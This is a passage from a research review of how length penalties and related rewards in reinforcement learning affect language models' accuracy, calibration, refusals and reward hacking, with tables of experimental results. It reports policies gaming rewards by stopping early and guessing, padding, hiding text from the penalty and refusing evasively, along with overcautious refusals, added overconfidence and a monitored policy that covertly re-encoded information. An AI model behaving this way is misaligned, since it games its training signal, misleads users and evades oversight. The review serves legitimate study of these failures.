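| *DLER* | 54.9% | 2,508 | 64.6% | 2,196 |

*DLER* uses plain truncation, which doesn't distinguish between derivation and checking. It was about three points more accurate than APR at both sizes and used only 59 more tokens per response. APR is still on the frontier that Chang and colleagues claim for it, since no other model was more accurate with shorter responses.

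The 8,192-token limit makes all the trained models look better relative to the untrained ones than they would with a higher limit. The untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model failed to finish reasoning in 351 of 480 attempts at AIME 2024 problems, so much of the apparent gain in accuracy comes from finishing within the limit.

APR shortened the tail more than the uniform methods did. The tail made up 14% of the reasoning from APR's 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 23% for *DLER*. Those shares and the average lengths imply that APR's model spent roughly 1,700 tokens reaching an answer and the *DLER* model roughly 1,600. APR preserved slightly more of the derivation, as intended, but still got fewer answers right. Either some of the checking was useful or the rest of the *DLER* training recipe was better, and this comparison can't show which.

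Chang and colleagues did not train a model with the same β applied to the whole response, which would have isolated the effect of targeting. Their training algorithm, DAPO, also penalizes responses that approach the length limit, so even the APR models had some uniform pressure on length. They credit that penalty with much of DAPO's speed in shortening responses. With β at 0.0005, ordinary GRPO needed 600 training steps to shorten responses as much as DAPO did in 50.

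*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* provides better evidence for targeting specific steps. Its selective penalty used fewer tokens than a penalty applied evenly to all steps, at the same accuracy. The saving came from judging which steps mattered instead of assuming that everything after the first answer was waste.

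## Do length penalties reduce or increase factual errors?

Length penalties can reduce or increase factual errors. A shorter answer usually contains fewer false claims because it contains fewer claims overall. But in the most direct experiment, a strong length penalty made a model get more trivia questions wrong while stating slightly more confidence in its answers. Both findings can be true because the first counts false claims within an answer and the second counts questions answered wrongly.

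### Three ways to count errors

Suppose a model can answer a question with 20 claims that are 80% accurate or with eight claims that are 90% accurate:

| | Longer answer | Shorter answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 20 | 8 |
| True claims | 16 | 7.2 |
| False claims | 4 | 0.8 |
| Share of claims that are false | 20% | 10% |

The shorter answer has fewer errors but leaves out more than half of the true claims. Someone who asks about a medicine may be worse off if one of the missing facts is a dangerous interaction, even though the answer contains no false claim about the interaction.

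The number of false claims in a response can fall while the share of claims that are false stays the same. If a model randomly dropped ten claims from a response with 16 true claims and four false ones, it would keep about eight true claims and two false ones. Each remaining claim would be as likely to be false as before. A lower share means that the model has become better at selecting which claims to include or has learned more facts.

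When a question has a single short answer, such as the name of a capital city, the model has no extra claims to drop, so the useful measure is the share of questions it answers wrongly. A model can lower that share by answering more questions correctly or by declining to answer more often. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish a wrong answer from a refusal.

### A penalty that made trivia answers worse

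Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, using GRPO and prompts from UltraFeedback, a collection of general requests. The reward was the score from an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, minus λ points per 100 tokens. They set λ to 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs at each value.

To test factual accuracy, they asked each model 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and had it state the probability that its answer was right. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers against the reference answers. They also used 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and measured response length separately on 50 chat prompts. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals:

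| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% (53–58) | 52% (47–57) | 41% (29–52) |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% (78–82) | 82% (80–83) | 84% (82–85) |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.72 (0.71–0.74) | 0.71 (0.67–0.74) | 0.65 (0.62–0.69) |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 (0.23–0.28) | 0.30 (0.26–0.34) | 0.41 (0.32–0.50) |
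| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% (59–62) | 61% (59–63) | 62% (60–63) |

AUROC measures how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, calculated within groups of answers with similar confidence.

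Training without a penalty left accuracy and confidence almost unchanged, so the penalty caused the decline. At λ = 8, the changes in all four TriviaQA measures were statistically significant. At λ = 4, the model was somewhat less accurate and more confident, but those differences could be due to chance.

The policy became more overconfident mainly because it got more answers wrong. The gap between its average confidence and its accuracy grew by 19 points, from 24 to 43. Lower accuracy accounts for 15 of those points and higher stated confidence for the other four. Scaling down all the confidence figures wouldn't fully fix this, because the lower AUROC means they had also become a worse guide to which answers to trust.

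Lamparth and colleagues interpret the result as reward bias substitution, in which penalising length led the policy to express more confidence instead. This explains the higher confidence better than the lost accuracy, since a policy could state the same answers more confidently without getting more of them wrong. They also didn't test whether the reward model gave higher scores to confident wording in the trained policy's own responses.

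Missing detail can't explain the loss of accuracy either, because the answer to a trivia question is usually a name or a date, which leaves little to shorten. The unchanged MMLU score makes a general collapse unlikely, but MMLU tests whether the model can recognize the right option, which is easier than recalling a name. The model may therefore have become worse at recall without its MMLU score changing.

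Some of the apparent errors could also be refusals, which Lamparth and colleagues did not count, though they think refusals are unlikely to have increased. A small inconsistency in the figures at λ = 8 may be relevant. The calibration error (0.41) is smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy (0.43), which would be impossible if every measure covered the same answers. One possible reason is that some responses gave no readable confidence and counted only towards accuracy.

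The size of the effect is uncertain. The interval runs from 29% to 52% because the four runs differed widely; with 1,000 questions, chance would move a single run's accuracy by only about three points either way. The experiment also used only one small model, one reward model and one set of training prompts. Training capped responses at 256 tokens, so the experiment did not test long reports, and the higher penalty weight was severe. The experiment shows that a length penalty can make a model answer more questions wrongly, but not how often this happens at milder weights or in larger models.

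### When accuracy rewards make answers shorter

In long answers, rewarding accuracy can have much the same effect as penalizing length. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, trained two models, MiMo-7B and Qwen3-4B, to make fewer false claims. For long answers, a language model split each response into individual claims and checked them against reference documents. The reward was

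reward = (1 if every claim is supported, 0 if not) − 0.2 × F − 0.2 × D

where F is 1 for a badly formatted response and 0 otherwise. D is 0 for a rich answer, 0.5 for one with some extra detail and 1 for a bare one, so this reward penalizes answers for saying too little.

It still discourages long answers. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of passing the check, all of them pass 60% of the time in a 10-claim answer but only 36% of the time in a 20-claim answer. This lower pass rate reduces expected reward by 0.24, while the ten extra claims can add at most 0.2 through D.

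Answers did become shorter. The table compares each model before and after training, using the version in which the model summarized its reasoning for the checker. Facts Grounding asks questions about a supplied document, while FactScore and LongFact test what the model knows without one. The last two columns multiply the number of claims by the share that were true or false:

| Model and benchmark | Claims per answer | Share true | True claims | False claims |
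|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B, Facts Grounding | 14.2 → 5.4 | 85.2% → 94.0% | 12.1 → 5.1 | 2.1 → 0.3 |
| MiMo-7B, FactScore | 19.7 → 11.3 | 19.1% → 27.2% | 3.8 → 3.1 | 15.9 → 8.2 |
| MiMo-7B, LongFact | 23.3 → 15.9 | 84.7% → 91.2% | 19.7 → 14.5 | 3.6 → 1.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, Facts Grounding | 8.5 → 4.2 | 83.6% → 93.1% | 7.1 → 3.9 | 1.4 → 0.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, FactScore | 16.6 → 8.0 | 28.7% → 75.7% | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 |
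| Qwen3-4B, LongFact | 22.6 → 14.7 | 89.9% → 97.3% | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 |

Errors fell in every row, both in number and as a share of claims. The change in true claims varied much more. On FactScore, where most of the original claims were false, Qwen3-4B dropped about ten false claims per answer and gained a true one. On Facts Grounding, MiMo-7B lost seven true claims and fewer than two false ones. The Facts Grounding results are also weaker evidence, because the same model checked claims in both training and testing.

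Before training, MiMo-7B wrote almost as many claims on FactScore as on LongFact, although only 19% of its FactScore claims were true, compared with 85% on LongFact. A per-token penalty would discourage length equally on both benchmarks, because it doesn't depend on whether the claims are true.

Refusals explain part of the improvement. The share of fully correct FactScore responses from Qwen3-4B rose from 5% to 44%, but the metric counts a refusal as correct because it contains no false claim. Human reviewers found that the model declined to answer about 30% of these questions, which means it answered about 14% entirely correctly.

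Wang and colleagues regard evasively short answers as reward hacking and tried two other ways to encourage detail. The first rewarded the policy when a judge found its answer more informative than the starting model's, but this barely increased the number of claims. The second gave the policy more reward for producing as many claims as the starting model, up to a limit. This made answers more detailed, but accuracy on all three benchmarks was the lowest of any version they compared.

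### When rewards for coverage make answers longer

A reward for covering every requirement can have the opposite effect. In *Learning to Learn from Context*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model to answer questions about long documents. A judge checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward was the share of criteria met. Some criteria required the model to avoid unsupported statements.

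They started reinforcement learning from a model that they had already fine-tuned on example answers:

| Training | Tasks with every criterion met | Median reasoning tokens | Median answer tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 22.8% | 7,626 | 1,492 |
| Reinforcement learning, no length penalty | 24.6% | 10,481 | 2,569 |
| Reinforcement learning with a length penalty | 20.9% | 4,012 | 1,754 |

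Without a length penalty, answers became 72% longer and failed the criteria against hallucination more often. Wu and colleagues put the increase in failures at about 2%, but don't make clear whether they mean percentage points. They conclude that the model wrote more to satisfy the criteria and hallucinated more as a result. The reward makes this likely, because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion, and a false statement lowers the reward only if a criterion covers it.

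The length penalty in the last row applied to the reasoning, starting at 8,000 tokens and removing the whole reward by 16,000. Both the reasoning and the answers were shorter than without the penalty, but the model completed fewer tasks than before reinforcement learning. The results suggest that training for coverage can add errors along with length. But Wu and colleagues give no hallucination rate for this run, so they don't show whether the penalty removed those errors.

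### Longer answers can also be more accurate

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, combined a reward for coverage with one for truth. For each training question, they sampled eight answers from the base model, checked the claims against Wikipedia and made a checklist of the supported ones. One part of the reward depended on how many checklist facts a new answer covered and whether it stated them correctly. Another came from a model trained to estimate whether each claim was true, including claims outside the checklist.

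They also added a length penalty that was zero up to 850 tokens and then rose linearly to 1 at 2,048 tokens. During training, the responses of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model grew from about 100 tokens to about 700, and the penalty stayed close to zero.

The effect on accuracy depended on which parts of the reward they used. In the table, "precision" is the share of claims that the checker found support for. "Recall" compares the number of supported claims with a target of 32 for LongWiki and 64 for LongFact, and can't exceed 100%:

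| Reward | LongWiki precision | LongWiki recall | LongFact precision | LongFact recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 43.5% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 61.4% |
| Checklist only | 42.4% | 67.8% | 67.2% | 72.9% |
| Truth estimate only | 72.4% | 36.9% | 79.3% | 63.3% |
| Both | 55.2% | 68.1% | 70.4% | 77.6% |

With the checklist alone, the model covered more facts but became slightly less accurate. With the truth estimate alone, it became more accurate but lost nearly half its recall on LongWiki. Combining the two raised precision and recall on both benchmarks.

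If a model makes more claims per answer, the number of false claims can rise even when a higher share are true. On LongFact, the recall and precision figures imply that the base model makes about 39 supported and roughly 18 unsupported claims per answer, compared with about 50 and 21 after training with both rewards. These are estimates from averages, and an unsupported claim isn't necessarily false. But a reader who checks every claim might have slightly more to correct after training, even though a larger share of the claims are supported.

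An instruction-tuned Qwen model gave the wrong birth date, Oxford college and American law school for the lawyer Amal Clooney. After training, its answer was much longer and got all three right. Li and colleagues chose this example to illustrate their method, so it is weak evidence of how often longer answers replace errors with correct facts.

They also tested a reward for the number of claims, this time starting from a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. Rewarding factual accuracy alone raised precision on LongWiki from 53.2% to 64.7% and lowered recall from 50.3% to 47.2%. Adding a reward for more claims lowered precision to 56.8% but raised recall to 61.6%. As in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, rewarding quantity reduced accuracy somewhat, but here the model was still more accurate than the starting model.

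Li and colleagues credit the length penalty with keeping answers concise, but they don't report a training run without it. The penalty subtracted almost nothing from the reward during training, so the improvement in accuracy probably came from the other rewards.

### A penalty can act differently on hedges and refusals

A hedge, such as "I'm not certain, but I think it was 1911", makes an answer longer, while a refusal can make it much shorter. A length penalty may therefore remove hedges and encourage refusals, although both indicate that the model is unsure.

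At the higher penalty weight that Lamparth and colleagues used, a 12-token hedge lowers the reward by 0.96 points. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the hedge makes up for this only if judges would prefer the hedged answer about 72% of the time without the penalty. Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence that many reward models already give lower scores to correct answers with hedges, so the penalty adds to that disadvantage.

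Lamparth and colleagues describe a 2026 audit of the same reward model, in which another team rewrote responses without changing their length. The reward model gave higher scores to versions with hallucinated supporting details or a made-up quotation from a named official, while a stronger language model judged the originals better. A length penalty can't correct this, because it lowers the score equally for true and false details of the same length. The audit didn't test whether a policy trained on these scores would learn to invent details.

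It is plausible, then, that the penalized policy in the trivia experiment had learned to leave out caveats. But Lamparth and colleagues measured the probabilities it stated, not how often it used hedging language, so their experiment doesn't show this.

Refusals depend first on how the reward treats them. If a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, even a guess with a 5% chance of being right is worth more than "I don't know". Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, trained two models on Natural Questions with this reward. They compared it with the fixed rewards of an earlier method, TruthRL, which gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer:

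| Model | Training | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Prompt only | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reward for correctness only | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1 | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Prompt only | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reward for correctness only | 37.0% | 0% | 63.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1 | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% |

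Rewarding only correctness eliminated refusals in both models. The Qwen model then gave more correct answers and more wrong ones than before training, so it would have looked better if judged on accuracy alone. With the fixed rewards, wrong answers became rare, but the models also declined questions they could have answered.

GRPO's normalization helps explain the excess of refusals. If a group contains three wrong answers with a reward of −1 and one refusal with a reward of 0, the refusal gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58. These advantages would be the same if the refusal's reward were −0.9. Early in training, groups with only wrong answers and refusals are common enough to push the policy towards refusing everything.

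As a remedy, Gao and colleagues propose rewarding a refusal only when none of the sampled responses is correct. If at least one is correct, a refusal earns −1, the same as a wrong answer. Training starts with a mixture of this rule and the plain correctness reward, so that the policy learns to answer before it learns when to decline. After this training, the Llama model answered 42.7% of the questions correctly, declined 40.6% and got 16.7% wrong.

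A length penalty could produce the same excess of refusals without any reward for refusing. If the penalty also applies to wrong answers, a five-token refusal is penalised much less than a 100-token wrong answer. A refusal would have little advantage over a wrong answer that was a single name, since that is about as short as "I don't know".

When refusals do earn a reward, a length penalty changes how likely the policy must be to answer correctly for answering to have a higher expected reward than refusing. Wang and colleagues gave 0.1 for refusing to answer a short question, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so answering has the higher expected reward when the chance of being right is above 10%. If a developer added a penalty of 0.001 per token, and working out an answer took 200 tokens more than refusing, that threshold would rise to 30%.

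There is some evidence that length penalties can lead to refusals in practice. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Miao and colleagues (2025), who trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with a length penalty and found overcautious refusals late in training. But Miao and colleagues gave only examples and did not compare the number of refusals with an unpenalized policy's. Similar penalties seem to have made one policy overconfident and others overcautious, so the effect on factual errors can't be predicted from the penalty alone.

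### Asking for a short answer

A user who asks for a short answer can ask a follow-up question if something seems to be missing. But a length penalty in training may affect people who never asked for a short answer. For example, the model lost accuracy on the trivia questions after training that penalized length on other kinds of prompts.

Asking a model for a short answer also carries risks, especially when the question contains a mistake. If someone asks why Marie Curie won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Physics, the answer "For discovering radium and polonium" gives the right reason but doesn't mention that the prize was in chemistry. Adding the correction takes a few more words, but a short answer can still include one. The ODIN policy, for example, corrected a false sum in 18 tokens.

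A user or developer can also specify what a short answer must include, for instance by asking the model to be brief but to admit when it doesn't know. Such instructions can matter even for a model trained to decline questions it can't answer. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues put an instruction to say "I don't know" in half of the training prompts and none of the test prompts. In testing, the model never declined, and its accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. They recommend keeping the instruction in the system prompt.

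A fair comparison of training a model to be brief with asking it to be brief would train one copy of a model with a length penalty, ask another copy for short answers, and match the average length of their answers. None of the experiments described here did this. The closest evidence is Dubois and colleagues' earlier finding that asking for concise answers lowered length-controlled ratings for all six models they tested, but those ratings measured a judge's overall preference rather than factual accuracy.

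## How do models exploit a length penalty?

A length penalty rewards a policy for writing less, so the policy can often increase its reward without answering any better. The simplest way is to stop early and guess, since a quick guess can score higher than a long attempt after the penalty. Once the policy mostly guesses, it samples few long attempts, so training provides little evidence that they succeed.

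A policy can also put text where the penalty doesn't count it, as some policies did by merging a whole solution into one step. Reasoning in a language that needs fewer tokens would similarly lower a token count.

Readers can spot most of these exploits in the outputs. They are less likely to notice when responses do get shorter but the policy now scores well because of some other feature that the reward model overvalues. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution and argue that the usual tests of a length correction can't detect it.

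### Why reducing one bias can increase another

A learned reward model usually has several biases at once. It may give too much reward to length, confident wording and agreement with the user, and these features are correlated in the text that models write. A hedge, for example, adds words and makes an answer sound less confident. Changing the pressure on length during training therefore tends to change the other features too.

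Lamparth and colleagues measured one such link, between length and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They analysed 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts about conflicts where other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster were 124.5 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the post, so a length penalty might favour endorsement. But the link was not reliable when they measured sycophancy using separate yes-or-no verdicts from the models. In their training experiment, a length penalty made a model less accurate on trivia and slightly more confident, but didn't significantly change its sycophancy. A correlation in existing responses is a reason to monitor a feature, but it doesn't show that training will change it.

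Similarly, *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li et al., 2023) found that reducing an image classifier's reliance on one misleading cue can increase its reliance on another.

### A worked example

The mechanism is easiest to see in a model from the same paper that reduces each response to three numbers: length, confidence and true quality. Each is measured in standard deviations from the reference policy's average. The true reward is w × quality, but the reward model also puts weight on the other two:

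reward = a × length + b × confidence + w × quality

The reference policy's responses follow a normal distribution. Among them, length has a correlation of ρ with confidence and σ with quality (σ is not the logistic function here). Confidence and quality are uncorrelated.

As before, the optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales. With a normal distribution and a linear reward, this moves the averages and leaves the spread unchanged:

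average length = (a + ρb + σw)/β

average confidence = (ρa + b)/β

average quality = (σa + w)/β

Setting a to zero corrects the length bias. This changes average confidence by −ρa/β and the true return, which is w times average quality, by −σaw/β.

Suppose a = 0.5, w = β = 1, ρ = −0.6 and σ = 0.4, so that longer responses tend to be less confident and better. With b = 0.5, the averages are:

| Reward | Length | Confidence | True return |
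|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Length weight removed | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The correction shortens responses, as intended. It also raises confidence by 0.3, because the reward for length had favoured less confident responses, and lowers true return by 0.2, because that reward had also favoured better responses.

In this example, confidence rises only because the correction removes something that was holding it down. The reward model's weight on confidence, b, is the same before and after the correction and doesn't appear in either formula for the change, so confidence would rise by 0.3 even if b were zero. The paper describes optimization pressure as moving from length to confidence, which is only loosely true here.

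A length penalty can also subtract more than the original bias. If the penalty weight is λ, the changes become −ρλ/β and −σλw/β. With λ = 1, which is twice the original bias, confidence rises by 0.6 and true return falls by 0.4. Halving λ halves the loss in return, but no positive λ improves the return in this example.

The outcome depends on the reference policy as well as the reward model. If σ were −0.4, meaning longer responses tended to be worse, removing the same length weight would raise the true return by 0.2.

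### The possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by whether the true reward changes and whether any other spurious feature changes. A feature is spurious if changing it alone doesn't affect the true reward. In their worked example, longer responses tend to be better, but length is still spurious because the true reward depends only on quality.

| True reward | No other spurious feature changes | Another spurious feature changes |
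|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The worked example is a case of harmful substitution.

The definition counts a change in either direction as a side effect. If a length correction made an overconfident model less confident, the table would still list that change, though most developers would welcome it. The classification also excludes changes in features that carry some information about quality, so it can leave out harmful substitutions.

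Overcorrection happens either because the developer subtracted too much or because the targeted feature carried useful information. To find out which, Lamparth and colleagues suggest applying the correction at several partial strengths. If some strength gives a better true reward than no correction, the full correction was too large. If none does, weakening the correction won't solve the problem.

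The outcome can also depend on which responses are used to estimate the bias. In one of the paper's simulations, the reward includes both length and its square, so the effect of added length differs between short and long responses. The correction was estimated on two sets of responses, with the same reward model and reference policy. On responses of average length, the fitted weight on length was 1.0, and removing it lowered the true return by 0.10. On responses that averaged 1.5 standard deviations shorter, the fitted weight was −1.4. Removing this negative weight added a reward for length, and the true return rose by 0.14.

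### Why a fixed test set can't identify the outcome

Developers often check a length correction on a fixed set of responses. They might measure whether the reward model still picks the better answer, or whether its score still rises with length. The second check is of little use if they estimated the length bias on the same responses, because the standard correction sets the fitted weight on length to exactly zero on those responses. It leaves the fitted weights on the other features unchanged. Training then produces a policy that writes different responses from the ones they checked.

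Lamparth and colleagues prove that the problem goes beyond this one check. Their proof uses one test set, one reward model and one correction, but four reference policies. The reward gives length, confidence and quality a weight of 1 each, only quality matters, and the three features are uncorrelated in the test set. The correction removes the weight on length. With β = 1 and 0.25 chosen for the one correlation that the proof leaves open, the results are:

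| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in true return | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The test set is the same in all four rows, so any score calculated from it must also be the same. This holds even if the developer knows the true reward of every test response, adds more test questions, or tracks more features in the test responses.

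The theorem shows that such cases exist but doesn't establish how common they are. It also requires the test responses to be distributed differently from the reference policy's. If the test responses come from the reference policy and the developer knows β, the developer can reweight them by exp(reward/β) to estimate what the trained policy would write. This estimate becomes unreliable when training favours responses that the reference policy rarely produced, because the test set contains few of them.

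Some evidence suggests that a reward model's test scores can mislead. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ivison and colleagues in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest PPO policy.

Evaluation metrics based only on rankings also miss changes in the scale of the reward. If a developer doubles every reward, each comparison has the same winner, but the policy trains as if β had been halved. Removing a bias can also change the scale. With a = 0.5, b = w = 1, ρ = −0.6 and σ = −0.4, removing the length weight raises the average squared reward from 1.25 to 2. The rewards become more spread out, so the KL term has less relative influence. Reporting the standard deviation of the rewards before and after a correction would reveal such a change.

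### What extra measurement is enough?

A second theorem in the paper gives a sufficient test. The developer trains one policy with the original reward and another with the corrected reward, then compares their responses. The comparison must include the true reward and the average of each remaining spurious feature.

This result follows almost directly from the definitions, because these quantities define the outcomes. The assumptions are harder to meet. The developer needs a way to measure the true reward and a complete list of spurious features. The theorem also assumes that rewards and features are bounded, that no feature duplicates another, and that each feature can vary while the others stay fixed. Text doesn't always meet the last assumption. For instance, a three-word response can't contain 50 exclamation marks, so the number of exclamation marks can't vary independently of length.

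The theorem concerns policies that exactly maximize the KL-regularized objective. But the comparison uses only the two policies' outputs, so Lamparth and colleagues can extend it to DPO, which has no separate reward model to inspect.

Comparing averages can miss changes that cancel out. A policy might become more confident on questions it gets wrong and less confident on questions it gets right, with no change in average confidence. The list of features will also be incomplete in practice, so a developer can conclude at most that there was no substitution among the features measured.

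### Re-testing two published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues re-tested two existing corrections on five reward models. These were post-hoc calibration, described earlier, and a method by Fein and colleagues that finds a direction in the reward model's internal representation associated with a bias and removes it. They then used the reward models to pick the best of several sampled responses.

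On AlpacaEval, calibration reduced the average absolute correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037, calculated in the usual way over all prompts together. But a reward model that picks the best response compares answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four most recent reward models all ended with a negative correlation, and for three of them it was larger in magnitude than before calibration. On GSM8K, all five reward models ended with a positive correlation, and for the four most recent it was larger than before.

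Correcting scores for length by subtracting a fitted line can create a preference for short answers where there was none. Suppose a simple question has two answers of 100 and 200 tokens that both score 1, and a harder one has two answers of 500 and 600 tokens that both score 3. Length doesn't affect the score within either question, but a straight line fitted through all four answers rises by about 0.47 per 100 tokens. Subtracting that line makes the shorter answer to each question score about 0.47 higher than the longer one.

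Answer quality showed mixed effects. The length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate fell in two cases and rose in two others, and GSM8K accuracy fell by 3.6 points in one case. Two of these declines were larger than the measurement uncertainty. Fein and colleagues' method still improved results for four of the five reward models.

The re-test shows that the usual statistic can indicate success even when the chosen answers have become worse. The re-test didn't measure the other features, so it doesn't show whether the declines came from substitution or overcorrection. Training a policy on the corrected scores would be a harder test than choosing among finished responses.

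### A survey of 30 methods

The same paper surveys 30 published methods for reducing biases in preference learning, many of them aimed at length. None reports enough evidence to certify a success:

| Evidence on the policy's responses | Methods |
|---|---|
| True reward fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| True reward rose, but no full check of other features | 12 |
| No measurement of the change in true reward | 13 |

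The five methods in the top row include Singhal and colleagues' length-balanced data, Park and colleagues' DPO length term, and the two re-tested corrections, whose declines come from the re-test. A decline in one setting doesn't mean that a method fails in general. For example, as an earlier section described, balancing the data gave Singhal and colleagues their best result on one dataset.

The other 25 methods lack evidence, but that doesn't mean they fail. All 12 in the middle row could be clean successes. Most of the methods also predate the standard, which Lamparth and colleagues introduced in this paper. The most useful finding is that none of the surveyed works measured confidence in the trained policy's responses, although a length penalty discourages hedges and many reward models prefer confident wording.

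### Hacking that remains after a length penalty

Miao and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* that reward hacking, including the overcautious refusals described earlier, continued after they added a length penalty. Lamparth and colleagues regard this as a case of substitution that nobody had yet named. That is plausible, since a refusal is short and a reward model may score caution highly.

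Reward hacking seen under a length penalty may have existed already, or the penalty may have caused it. If a policy refuses just as often without the penalty, the penalty has failed to remove an existing exploit. If refusals increase only when the penalty is added, the policy has more likely substituted one exploit for another. Miao and colleagues don't report this comparison, so we can't tell from their results which happened.

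Training can have side effects of this kind without any length penalty. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Africa and Mani in which training a model to be more consistent led to misbehaviour the training hadn't targeted. They also cite work by Farquhar and colleagues (2025) in which a monitored policy covertly re-encoded information. These cases support the idea that suppressing one behaviour can produce another, but they are little evidence of how often length penalties do so.

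### When the reward pays for length instead

Developers have also tried rewarding longer reasoning, but the easiest way for a policy to earn that reward is to pad its answer or repeat itself.

Rewarding length directly may lead to reward hacking and can't by itself improve reasoning, according to *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025). Such rewards are tempting because responses lengthen as accuracy rises in some successful training runs. Both increased when Chen, Min and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on maths with a verifiable reward. They also tried a separate reward for longer responses and another for complex reasoning actions, and concluded that length is a result of better performance, not a cause of it.

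Their other experiments suggest that a developer doesn't need a length reward to get longer reasoning. On a 7-billion-parameter model, responses lengthened faster and accuracy on test problems was higher when every update used fresh samples from the current policy. Sampling more varied responses, with a temperature of 1.2 instead of 0.6 or 1.0, also made responses lengthen faster and improved AIME 2024 scores. However, too high a temperature can fill responses with repetition and gibberish.

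A reward for length is safer if it has an upper limit. Sinha, Frunza and colleagues (2025), in *Chart-RVR*, trained three-billion-parameter models to answer questions about charts. One part of their reward was

length reward = 1 if η₁ ≤ L ≤ η₂, 0 otherwise

where L is the length of the response in tokens and η₁ and η₂ are the two thresholds. They chose this form because longer reasoning often helps, but very long reasoning can lead a model to overthink and hallucinate. Within the permitted range, extra tokens earn nothing, so this part of the reward gives the policy no reason to keep padding.

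A model can still gain reward by padding a response that falls just below the lower threshold. A length within the range, a correct answer and a correct format each earn 1, so padding a short response into the range adds as much reward as correcting its answer. A well-formatted wrong answer within the range earns 2 from these three parts, the same as a well-formatted correct answer outside it.

Sinha and colleagues include other rewards that may discourage filler. Before weighting, the policy earns up to 3 points for identifying the chart type and reconstructing the underlying data, and up to 2 for reasoning that resembles a reference explanation. Filler that makes the reasoning less like the reference would lower the reasoning reward. A more direct fix would be to give the length reward only for correct answers. The well-formatted wrong answer would then earn 1, while the correct answer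 outside the length range would still earn 2.

### Which defences work?

The best-supported defence against early stopping is to apply the length term only to correct answers, as many of the reasoning methods described earlier do. Verma (2026) similarly recommends making a reward with several parts conditional on correctness if the policy exploits the combination, in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book based on training runs with one or a few GPUs. The warning sign is that training reward rises while test results fall. In one of Verma's runs, the reward rose for 1,302 steps as accuracy declined.

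This defence requires a reliable check of the answer. Open-ended chat usually has no such check, and the policy is most likely to substitute confidence, agreement and length for one another there. Even with a check, the policy can still change anything the check doesn't cover, such as how it explains a correct result.

A stronger KL term limits every change. In the worked example, doubling β halves the rise in confidence to 0.15 and the loss of true return to 0.1, but it also halves the gain from rewarding quality, from 1 to 0.5. Similarly, in experiments by Singhal and colleagues and by Park and colleagues, a strong KL term controlled length but reduced quality somewhat.

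Developers can also correct several biases together. In the worked example, removing the reward's weight on confidence as well as on length lowers average confidence from 0.5 to 0. True return stays at 1.0, so correcting for confidence doesn't recover the return lost by correcting for length. Average length rises again, from 0.1 to 0.4, because confident responses tended to be short and the reward no longer favours them. Each added correction can interfere with earlier ones, and the model can still exploit biases that the developer hasn't listed.

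Some methods change the reward model's training data instead. RRM, introduced earlier, pairs prompts with responses written for other prompts and labels those responses as worse. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the method comes with a guarantee that the reward model won't learn superficial features as shortcuts. The guarantee holds only if the assumed causal model of people's preferences is right, and preference data alone can't confirm that.

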